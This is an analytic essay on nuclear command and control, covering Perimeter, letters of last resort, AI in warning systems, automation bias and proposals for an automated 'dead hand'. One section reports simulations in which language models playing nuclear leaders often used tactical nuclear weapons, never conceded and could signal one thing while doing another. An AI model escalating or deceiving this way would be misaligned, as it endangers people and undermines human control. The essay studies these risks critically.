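The crew also could not learn what the leaders had wanted. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, on the assumption that it was an accident. If their links to the crew had then failed, the crew would have seen an explosion followed by silence, just as it would after a decapitation strike. Leaders who were still alive would have had no way to withdraw the permission they had given, or to tell the crew about a ceasefire agreed after the links went down.

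### American rockets, aircraft and timers

The United States also planned for losing contact with its leaders, but kept more people in the launch chain. President Eisenhower ordered a minimum emergency communications network in 1958. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, the Air Force and Navy then built incompatible systems, and each service could reach only its own forces.

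From the 1960s until 1991 the Air Force also had command rockets. The final version was a Minuteman missile, based in Missouri, that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. A crew could record a launch message and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the message to forces across a wide area. The people who received it still had to check its codes and carry out the order, whereas Perimeter's rockets send commands straight to missiles. The American rocket also played no part in the decision to retaliate, since it carried an order that someone with authority had already given.

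Airborne launch control allows silo missiles to be launched from an aircraft if the underground launch centres are lost. Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990, and the E-6B is now the aircraft assigned to launch the missiles. The ground centres send a signal that blocks the aircraft's commands and resets a timer in each silo. If every centre stops sending the signal for long enough, the timer runs out and the silo begins to accept commands from the air.

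The timer runs out whether a warhead has destroyed the launch centres or a loose circuit card has jammed them, as one did in Wyoming in 2010. A false silence is less dangerous here than in Perimeter because it only leaves the silo open to commands from the aircraft. The officers aboard still need a valid coded order, and two of them must act together to send the launch command. Since about 1993, when predelegation reportedly ended, that order has had to come from the president or a lawful successor.

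Before then, the American system resembled Perimeter more closely, because predelegated authority took effect under essentially the same two conditions. Blair called this an American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and authority spread among more commanders. This gave more officers the chance to order a launch wrongly, but each had a staff, several radios and some freedom to judge. The United States never linked explosion sensors to a launch crew as the Soviet Union did, though some strategists have since proposed an American equivalent.

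### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain relies on submarines and has kept at least one on patrol at all times since 1969. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays in a safe on board. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, using the commander's own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

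The commander opens the letter only after a series of checks has shown that the British state no longer functions. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The submarine does not need a code from shore to fire, so its crew could carry out an instruction to retaliate alone.

| Arrangement | What happens when contact fails | Where a person decides |
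|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Authority passes to a bunker crew if sensors have also detected nuclear explosions | Leaders when they switch it on, and probably the crew before it fires the rockets |
| American command rockets, until 1991 | Rockets broadcast an existing order | Whoever gives the order, and the crews who receive it |
| American airborne launch control | Timers open the silos to an aircraft | The president or a successor, and the officers who send the command |
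| British letters | The commander opens the letter | The prime minister in advance, and the commander on whether the state has gone |

The British commander also has more time, because a hidden submarine can listen for days, while a bunker crew that expects more warheads to land on the surviving missiles may have to act within half an hour. A longer silence is much better evidence that the leaders are dead. In the earlier example, silence after an attack left a 33 per cent chance that they were. Suppose that living leaders would need six hours on average to restore a link, and could succeed at any moment. After another half hour of silence, the chance that they are dead rises only to 35 per cent. After a day, it is about 96 per cent.

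A prime minister writes the letter in peacetime, without knowing who would attack or why, whereas Soviet leaders would have switched Perimeter on during the crisis that led to its use. The letter's existence is public but its contents are secret, so an enemy cannot count on a prime minister having ruled out retaliation. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office.

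## AI in nuclear warning, and whether people catch its mistakes

Perimeter's equipment reportedly checked for explosions and silence by following rules that engineers had written, and most American warning software works in much the same way. In machine learning, the method behind most recent AI, engineers instead give a program many examples with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its own answers match. The program can find patterns that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But the people who built it often cannot explain a particular answer, which makes that answer harder for a duty officer to check.

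### What AI does now

AI could do at least five separate jobs in nuclear warning and command, and they are at very different stages:

| Task | United States | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sensor data | Rule-based software in use, machine learning under test | Automated, but AI's role is unclear |
| Fusing sources | In use at NORAD | Unclear |
| Routing messages | Related tools in development, nuclear use only proposed | Unclear |
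| Predicting an adversary's moves | Analysts' tools reportedly in use, no nuclear system named | Unclear |
| Drafting options for leaders | Related tools in use in conventional war, nuclear use only proposed | Conventional trials, nuclear use unclear |

Classification is the oldest of these jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a missile's launch and path and pass the result to people for validation. Planners have preferred such programs because the same input always gives the same output. Machine learning is at an earlier stage. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that American agencies are exploring its use to tell real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) likewise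 suggests that AI could improve how an already semi-automated system processes and verifies warning data.

NORAD's Pathfinder program already uses AI to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Officers previously had to work with separate systems. Fusing the data helps them assess threats faster, but it can hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose infrared data make an attack look 100 times more likely and radar data make it look 100 times less likely. A program that multiplies these two factors will report no change, as if neither sensor had detected anything. Officers would want to know about such a contradiction, since mismatched displays helped expose the false alarms of June 1980. Designers can avoid the problem by showing each sensor's reading beside the combined one.

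Hays suggests that AI could detect jamming and reroute messages faster than people can. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing programs that defend networks by themselves, although not specifically for nuclear use. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally bypass a key decision-maker. Authority would then shift to whoever still received the messages, even though no one had chosen to delegate it.

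The evidence on the use of AI for prediction is vaguer. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing tools "could be and often are" applied to diplomatic messages and intelligence reports to look for signs of rising tension, but they do not name a nuclear system that uses one.

Drafting options is the most sensitive job for AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that American commanders in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps identify targets, to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Some analysts propose using similar tools in nuclear planning to model how an enemy might respond to each option. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

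The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, but commanders' later statements suggest wider use. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop. He also spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, so much of the adoption was still to come. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 while integrating AI and autonomous systems. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also want AI to play a key role in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

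Too little is public about Russia and China for a similar account. China reportedly issues missile alerts fast enough to suggest automatic processing, but the speed doesn't show whether machine learning is involved. Kahn and colleagues note that both countries are experimenting with AI aids in their conventional command structures. Both have also said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment would still allow AI to do any of the five jobs.

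### No real attacks to learn from

Infrared satellites regularly detect missile launches, so a program has plenty of examples of launches to learn from, but none of a nuclear missile attack. Mishra and Reiner list the shortage of military training data as a general limit on such systems. IGCC's *Dispatch from the 2024 STRATCOM Deterrence Symposium* reports that speakers at the Strategic Command event worried that poor data could lead to escalatory decisions.

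Engineers can make up for the lack of data on real attacks by simulating them, but a simulation contains only what its makers thought to include. If they expect a massive strike, the program will learn that a real attack involves hundreds of missiles. Petrov's instructors had taught him the same thing, which helped him dismiss a false alarm but would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. A program trained on simulated attacks might also be very confident that the test scenario of November 1979 was a real attack, because that scenario was a simulation like the ones it was trained on.

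Rare inputs cause a further difficulty. A simple program that sorts signals into "attack" and "no attack" adds up the evidence into a number *z* and converts it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The program reports an 88 per cent chance of attack when *z* is 2 and a 99.995 per cent chance when *z* is 10. In training, a large *z* usually means strong evidence. But an unfamiliar signal, such as an extreme reading from a damaged sensor, can also produce a large *z*, and the formula has no term for how unfamiliar the signal is. The program may therefore report its highest probabilities of attack for signals unlike any in its training data. Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to set its threshold without knowing what those inputs will look like.

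Testing cannot easily establish how often such a program would raise a false alarm. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e⁻ʳᵀ, which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per century, testers would need about 300 years of data without a false alarm. If the United States had 50 years of usable satellite recordings and the program raised no false alarms on them, the true rate could still be as high as one in 17 years. No amount of recorded data could directly measure the chance of a missed attack.

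People have not seen a nuclear attack either, and they also train on simulations. But an officer can telephone a radar site, consider the political situation, or notice that an attack makes no military sense. A program can do these things only if its designers have given it the information it needs and a way to use it.

### VRYAN, a prediction system that confirmed its makers' fears

In the early 1980s the Soviet KGB tried to predict an American attack with a computer model, as part of a programme called VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. According to a secret 1990 report by an American intelligence oversight board, the model held about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Analysts believed that below 40 per cent the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior and might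 tempt the United States to strike. In 1984 the figure was 45 per cent.

KGB stations abroad supplied reports for the wider programme. Moscow sent them lists of signs to watch for, such as lights on late in government offices and drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers reported alarming signs they did not believe in, because Moscow had asked for them. These reports strengthened Moscow's fears and led it to request more. He also said that during a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983, Moscow wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert.

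Bayes' theorem shows why such reports were nearly worthless. A report should change the estimated chance of an attack by the ratio

P(report | attack coming) / P(report | no attack coming)

If an officer will send an alarming report whether or not an attack is coming, the probability of the report is close to one in both cases, and so is the ratio of the two probabilities. A thousand such reports should not change the estimated probability of an attack. A model that counts each one as new evidence will move steadily towards predicting an attack.

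Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an American strike in 1983, and it is unclear how much those leaders relied on the VRYAN model. People chose VRYAN's weights, whereas a modern program would learn them from data. Learning the weights would not have solved the problem, because the reports fed into the model were selective. The model's precise percentage could also make Moscow's existing worry look like an independent finding.

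### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, could be used to predict an adversary's moves or draft options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

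| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

These percentages appear to rest on 14 appearances per model, so 7 per cent is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline but in every game with one. That is worrying for nuclear warning, which allows only minutes for a decision, although Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

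Payne also found that the models often recognised danger without predicting it. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a "final nuclear warning", which the accident rule turned into an all-out attack. Payne treats this as a failure of prediction, but Gemini's forecast of its opponent's choice was close. Even a program that predicts intentions perfectly can be wrong about what happens next if there is an accident.

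Results like these depend heavily on how researchers set the test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. A player with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each of 16 turns would use nuclear weapons in about 28 per cent of games, which explains part of the gap between the two studies but is still far below Payne's figures. Games that reward winning may push models towards force in a way that single questions do not.

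The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A leader who saw only one run would not know that another might recommend something different. The study has no human answers, so it cannot show whether experts would be more consistent.

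Neither study provides much evidence about warning systems. In both, language models chose actions based on written descriptions of crises. They were not given satellite or radar data, or asked whether a reported attack was real. A program that classifies infrared signals may have little in common with a language model, and could perform well or badly regardless of how language models behave in a game.

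### Experiments on automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. In a warning centre, officers might act on a false alarm because the machine raised it, or fail to look for a real attack because the machine gave no warning. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

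In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people trust an algorithm too much or too little in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether they had heard that the adviser was highly competent.

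Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

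There are other possible explanations. The public survey took place at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience of AI chatbots. The cadets were volunteers and all American, while the public sample came from nine countries. Training might help, which is encouraging, but a test that took a median of 12 minutes and had no consequences beyond a small course credit does not show how a tired officer would behave in the middle of the night with a president waiting.

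Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This older finding is more troubling for nuclear warning, because a good warning program would be right almost all the time. If it raised a serious false alarm once in ten years on average, an officer on a three-year posting would have about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing one.

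### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, trained crews relying on Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two allied aircraft. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile designed to attack radars. In April, the system also misclassified an American navy F/A-18 as a missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

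A British board of inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The system's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were too broad, and the aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working properly. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, had the crew waited.

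The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had worked well against missiles, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, probably successfully every time. But the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties while up to 60 Patriot units were operating, which created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Iraq's air force did not fly. Even a tiny error rate therefore led to deaths, and two of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged were friendly. The board also said the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software that suited a heavy missile attack, which they did not face in this war.

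The imbalance between real attacks and harmless events is more extreme in nuclear warning. Nuclear warning also has safeguards that the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked, including several command posts and dual phenomenology, and an American launch needs a president's order rather than a single crew's decision. The two cases are most alike at the first step, where a few officers have minutes to judge a machine's classification.

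Removing automation bias would not prevent every error of this kind. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Hays treats the case as a warning about automated systems that leave too little time for thought. Kahn and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, writing that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output under stress. The Navy's investigation partly supports both readings. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, while crew members reported it descending towards the ship, and they had only a few minutes to resolve the conflict.

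### Fewer false alarms, or a formality

The case for AI in nuclear warning is strongest for classifying signals, because a better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A program trained on decades of records of sunlit clouds, gas fires and falling rocket bodies may recognise them more reliably than an officer who has seen only a few. It does not tire, and it could compare a signal with every similar one on record within seconds. Fewer false alarms would also give officers more time to assess each one that remained.

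Even if AI reduces false alarms, it could make a mistaken launch more likely if officers scrutinize the remaining alarms less carefully. In 1979 NORAD's officers held 78 conferences on possible threats. Suppose officers wrongly accept one in 1,000 such alarms, or about one every 13 years. If AI cuts the number of alarms to eight a year but officers grow used to trusting it and wrongly accept one in 50, they would make a mistake about every six years. In general, cutting false alarms by a factor of *n* reduces mistakes only if the share that people wrongly accept rises by less than a factor of *n*.

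AI would give people more time to think only if commanders kept the human assessment at its present length and used the program alongside it. In Blair's timeline, warning teams take three minutes to assess an attack from Russia, and the president has seven minutes to decide. If AI cut the assessment to one minute, the president would have nine, but the extra two minutes would come from the step at which officers have caught every false alarm so far. The president would also start deliberating earlier, with infrared data alone, because the missiles would not yet be within range of ground radar.

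Other countries' use of AI may also reduce the time available for decisions. Correll warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use advanced AI to support targeting and spread convincing disinformation in ways that "compress decision timelines", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). If officers have to spend part of their three minutes deciding whether a report is genuine, a faster classifier may only make up for that lost time.

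Hays concludes that human oversight often fails under time pressure, complexity and automation bias, even when the rules require a human in the loop. An officer who sees only "attack, 99 per cent" and an approval button satisfies that requirement but has no basis for refusing.

### What an operator needs

To check a program's output properly, officers need data that the program has not processed. In November 1979, officers disproved a convincing but false attack warning on their screens by checking data directly from the sensors. If a fused display replaces those feeds, an officer can only judge whether the program's answer looks plausible. An explanation written by the same program is not independent evidence, because it may repeat the original mistake. Raw feeds help only if staff can read them, so warning centres would have to keep teaching people to interpret infrared and radar data even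 after a program normally did this for them.

The operator also needs enough time to use those data. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and a poor view of the sky. With more time, they probably would have found the error without any special insight. A commander could find the minimum time needed in a warning centre by running drills and measuring how long officers take to detect a false report, rather than how quickly they approve a true one.

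Such drills would also provide some of the training officers need. The survey of 9,000 people suggests that a little knowledge of AI may be worse than none or a lot, so a short introductory course could leave officers overconfident. They need practice with a program that is sometimes wrong, including in ways that look convincing. Since the real program will seldom fail, instructors have to create the failures themselves, on equipment with no connection to the live network.

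Finally, officers need to be allowed to doubt the machine. Blair claims that the Air Force fired crews for being slow to judge two alarms, which suggests that officers have not always had this freedom. The definitions of error in Strategic Command's 2011 instruction also gave operators some reason to report when in doubt. AI could add to this pressure, because an officer who wrongly overrules a program will have ignored a recorded warning, while one who accepts a false alarm can blame the software. Commanders would have to judge officers by whether their doubts were reasonable given the evidence at the time, even when the machine was right.

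## Do hypersonic, stealthy and cyber threats make automation necessary?

Good data and training are of little use to officers and presidents who have no time to apply them. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons would soon put American leaders in that position. They wrote that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Adam Lowther taught deterrence strategy at a research institute in Louisiana, and Curtis McGiffin is a retired Air Force colonel. Their argument has four steps:

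1. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and other new weapons shorten the time between warning and impact.
2. American leaders need some minimum time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order.
3. The time available will fall below that minimum, and the other ways of closing the gap are worse.
4. The president should therefore choose responses in advance and let a machine match one of them to the attack.

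Lowther and McGiffin call the first step "attack-time compression". They accept that it began decades ago with ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, but quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

A president who wants to launch before the first warhead lands has *F* − *D* − *P* minutes to decide, where *F* is the missile's flight time, *D* is the delay before sensors detect it, and *P* is the time that everyone except the president needs. In Blair's timeline for a Russian ICBM attack, that is 27 − 1 − 19, or seven minutes. Faster missiles reduce *F*, stealth increases *D*, and a cyberattack could increase *D* or *P*, but automating the decision reduces only *P*.

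### How fast the new missiles arrive

Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn in flight. Russia's Avangard is a glider that flies without power after a large rocket accelerates it. Lowther and McGiffin put the speed of such gliders at nearly 20 times the speed of sound. An ordinary ICBM warhead is about as fast, because similar rockets launch both, and it spends most of its flight above the air that slows a glider.

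The slowing is easy to estimate. A glider's wings or body must produce enough lift to hold it up, and lift always comes with drag. At very high speed it needs less lift, because the Earth's surface curves away beneath it. If *E* is the ratio of lift to drag, *v* the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* the distance from the Earth's centre, a gliding vehicle loses speed at the rate

(*g* − *v*²/*r*) / *E*

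*Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015) uses Pentagon flight data to estimate a lift-to-drag ratio, *E*, of 2.6 for the HTV-2, an American test glider. Such a glider slows by about 1.6 metres per second each second at 6 km/s, and by twice as much at 3 km/s.

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) used the same value in a computer model, in which a glider that started at 6 km/s lost half its speed over 6,000 km. In the paper's main example, the vehicle begins to glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site. By the formula above, it would reach a target 8,100 km from the launch site about 16 minutes later, or about 26 minutes after launch.

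Tracy and Wright also modelled a ballistic missile launched by the same rocket. It took slightly longer than the glider on its usual high arc, but was significantly faster on a low trajectory. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019), a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, claimed that gliders are slower than a traditional ICBM and so give leaders more time. That is true only if the ICBM flies on a low trajectory. In either case, gliders reduce the time available to the president by at most a few minutes. A better glider than the HTV-2 would lose less speed, but air resistance would still slow it.

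The six-minute figure is for a different weapon, a hypersonic cruise missile, which has an engine and flies at about five times the speed of sound. At roughly 1.5 km/s, it covers 540 km in six minutes, so the ship, submarine or aircraft that launches it must come within that distance of the target. Washington is close enough to the sea for such an attack, but the American silo fields are not, so this weapon mainly threatens leaders and coastal command posts.

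Automation would not get all the silo missiles out before a missile with a six-minute flight time arrived, either. Suppose satellites detect the attacking missile within a minute of its launch, and a machine then instantly completes every step before the silo missiles launch. The silo missiles still need five minutes to leave one after another, so *F* − *D* − *P* is 6 − 1 − 5, or zero.

### An older threat from submarines

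Nuclear states have long had another way to attack with very little warning, which is to fire a submarine's ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory that stays low and takes a shorter path to the target. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases this way, with flight times comparable to the time bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch. For example, a missile that averaged 4.5 km/s over 2,000 km would arrive in about seven and a half minutes.

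Many Americans already worried in the early 1980s that Soviet submarines could attack with little warning, though the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged this an unlikely role for their missiles. Russia faces the same danger from American submarines. *The Implications of Trident for START III and Beyond*, a briefing from the late 1990s, warned that submarine attacks gave so little warning that Russian silo missiles might already be unable to launch in time.

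Blair's timings showed that even a submarine missile that takes 12 minutes would land before launch crews could carry out a president's order. Lowther and McGiffin are therefore right that some attacks leave too little time for a human decision before impact, but new weapons did not cause this problem, which has existed since the Cold War.

Automation could also help most in this case. A machine that replaced every human step before the silo missiles launched would have six minutes to spare. It would have to act on whatever the sensors had reported in those six minutes, and nobody would ask whether the attack made sense.

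### When radar can detect each weapon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve hides anything below the horizon. Let *R* be the Earth's radius, *h* the object's height and *d* the distance at which a radar on the ground can first detect it. The line from the radar to the object just touches the ground at the radar, where it forms a right angle with the Earth's radius. By Pythagoras' theorem, (*R* + *h*)² = *R*² + *d*², and so

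*d* = √(2*Rh* + *h*²)

With *R* equal to 6,371 km and the weapon flying straight at the radar, the formula gives these results:

| Weapon | Height | Speed | Radar horizon | Time to reach the radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM warhead near the top of its arc | 1,000 km | 6 km/s | 3,700 km | 10 minutes |
| Glider late in its flight | 40 km | 4 km/s | 715 km | 3 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 30 km | 1.5 km/s | 620 km | 7 minutes |
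| Ordinary cruise missile | 100 m | 0.25 km/s | 36 km | 2.4 minutes |

The slowest weapon gives the least radar warning because it flies so low. The speeds in the table are round figures. Air bends radio waves, which extends the radar horizon for low-flying weapons by about 15 per cent, while hills can shorten it. The table is also calculated for a radar powerful enough to detect an object as soon as it rises above the horizon.

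Satellites can detect the flash of a hypersonic glider's rocket as easily as that of an ICBM, but radar confirms the glider later. Radar may confirm an ordinary ICBM attack shortly before the president's deadline at minute 17. For a glider with a 26-minute flight, a radar near the target would detect it only at about minute 23. A radar 3,000 km further forward might detect it at about minute 14, but the glider could steer around that radar.

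Infrared satellites could fill part of this gap because air friction heats the glider to well over 1,000°C. In Tracy and Wright's model, the older American satellites can detect a glider until it slows to 3.5 km/s, and the newer ones until it slows to 1.6 km/s. On the 8,100 km route, it would still be travelling at about 4 km/s near the end, fast enough for both to detect. The 1.6 km/s threshold comes from a 2004 study of a hypothetical system because the real figures are secret. A second infrared reading would help officers rule out a brief flash of sunlight, but it would come through the same satellites and ground stations as the first, so it would not satisfy dual phenomenology.

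Gliders would therefore push a president who wanted to launch on warning towards acting on infrared data alone. That is a serious loss, but automation cannot make up for it, because a machine could reach an answer sooner but would have no more evidence than the president.

A glider's ability to turn also makes its target uncertain. Lowther and McGiffin write that its destination can stay hidden until the last few seconds. Tracy and Wright find that it can divert less than this suggests, because turning uses up speed. By the time the newer satellites could no longer detect the glider, it could travel only about 200 km sideways and 400 km forwards, an area roughly the size of Pennsylvania, and ground radars could pick it up as it came closer. O'Brien adds that leaders would still know how many missiles were coming. But a president who does not know whether a missile is heading for a silo field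 or for Washington may feel pressure to act before finding out.

### Missiles that nobody detects

Stealthy cruise missiles are the hardest case for any warning system. Their engines' flash at launch is too small for satellites to detect reliably, and they can follow valleys and take roundabout routes. A cruise missile launched 1,000 km offshore flies for more than an hour, but a ground radar at the target might detect it only in the last two and a half minutes, so in the formula *F* is large but *D* is almost as large.

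Stealth can delay detection further. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly an object reflects radar waves. A missile that reflects a ten-thousandth as much as an ordinary one can therefore get ten times closer before the radar detects it, provided the horizon hides neither missile.

Raising the radar would give more warning. For a missile flying at 100 metres, a radar on a balloon at 3 km has a horizon of about 230 km, which gives 15 minutes' notice. A radar on an aircraft at 10 km has a horizon of about 390 km, which gives 26 minutes. These are upper limits, especially for a stealthy missile, and keeping radars in the air around the clock is expensive. O'Brien points out that the United States has worried about cruise missiles for decades. It tried radar balloons in the JLENS programme, which failed, and it keeps interceptors around Washington. In his view,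 the threat has not grown since the Cold War, when dozens of Soviet submarines might have fired such missiles at the capital.

If sensors miss the attack altogether, *D* equals *F* and reducing *P* cannot help, because a machine cannot respond to an attack that nobody has detected. It could respond to the explosions instead, as Perimeter was designed to do, but the launch would then come after impact. The problem would be whether anyone with authority had survived and could still reach the forces, and people would have more than a few minutes to work that out.

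### Whether retaliation has to leave before impact

The argument for automation assumes that the United States must order retaliation before the first warhead lands. This is true for silo missiles if the attack is large and accurate enough to destroy them, but submarines at sea can fire hours or days later.

Lowther and McGiffin know this. Before proposing automation they set out three alternatives:

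- The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways.
- It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent.
- It could place its own fast or stealthy missiles near its adversaries, to frighten them into arms control.

They find drawbacks in all three. Their main moral objection to the first is that the United States would have to accept many American deaths before responding. But launching earlier would not prevent those deaths, and neither would an automated system unless it deterred the attack altogether. Their practical objections are stronger. A first strike might kill the country's leaders, damage its communications and destroy part of its arsenal, and mobile missiles would require a radical change to a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years.

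A government that sees signs of an attack being prepared can also move its leaders, send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert. Lowther and McGiffin do not consider these uses of improved intelligence, which they link to a policy of striking first. A day's warning would help far more than the few minutes a faster computer might save. O'Brien thinks AI could help analysts find such signs. In 1962, the United States photographed a Soviet ship at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts connected the pictures only in January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended.

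The harder problem is a strike that kills the president and cuts the main communications links, followed by more missiles aimed at the silos. If successors and airborne commanders could not take over within about 20 minutes, the United States might lose its silo missiles before firing them. It could still fire from submarines if someone could send the order or had given the crews instructions in advance. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, duplicate communications and letters of last resort like Britain's. He would also restore mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft, so that a president could stay in the air, where it is fairly safe, for longer.

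Letters of last resort and predelegation carry their own risks, but both leave the final act to a person who can notice that something is wrong. Even an automated system would need better communication links, because its order must reach the missiles over the same network as a president's. If that network can survive an attack, the president or a successor can use it too.

In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had turned the original article into a straw man. He said that AI was only one of four possible answers and that his main concern was the ageing command system. He doubted that modernising its parts would save enough time, and feared that both the peacetime network and its emergency backup might fail before a president could act. This is a good case for rebuilding the network, but it does not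 show that launch decisions should be automated.

The case for automation is stronger for a country without safe submarines, because it might lose its whole arsenal by waiting to launch. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect the states that most fear losing their ability to strike back to be the most willing to accept risky automation. They add that a regime worried about a coup might also prefer automation, because it could then control its weapons through a few trusted people.

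*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries' beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, can affect how much risk they accept when putting AI into nuclear systems. AI might one day make submarines easier to find, though Horowitz and colleagues note that an attacker would have to track nearly all of them at once and in real time. If leaders believed this was possible, they would find the best argument for waiting much less convincing, even if the submarines were still safe.

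### An American dead hand with an automatic mode

In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) described their system in more detail. After an election, the new president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter those choices into the system, which could run in two modes.

In manual mode, AI would process warning data faster than the present system. During the emergency conference, it would show the president the previously chosen response that best fitted the attack, and the president would still decide. In automatic mode, the system would detect an attack, match it to a stored response and authorise the launch by itself. A president might switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, hoping to deter an attack.

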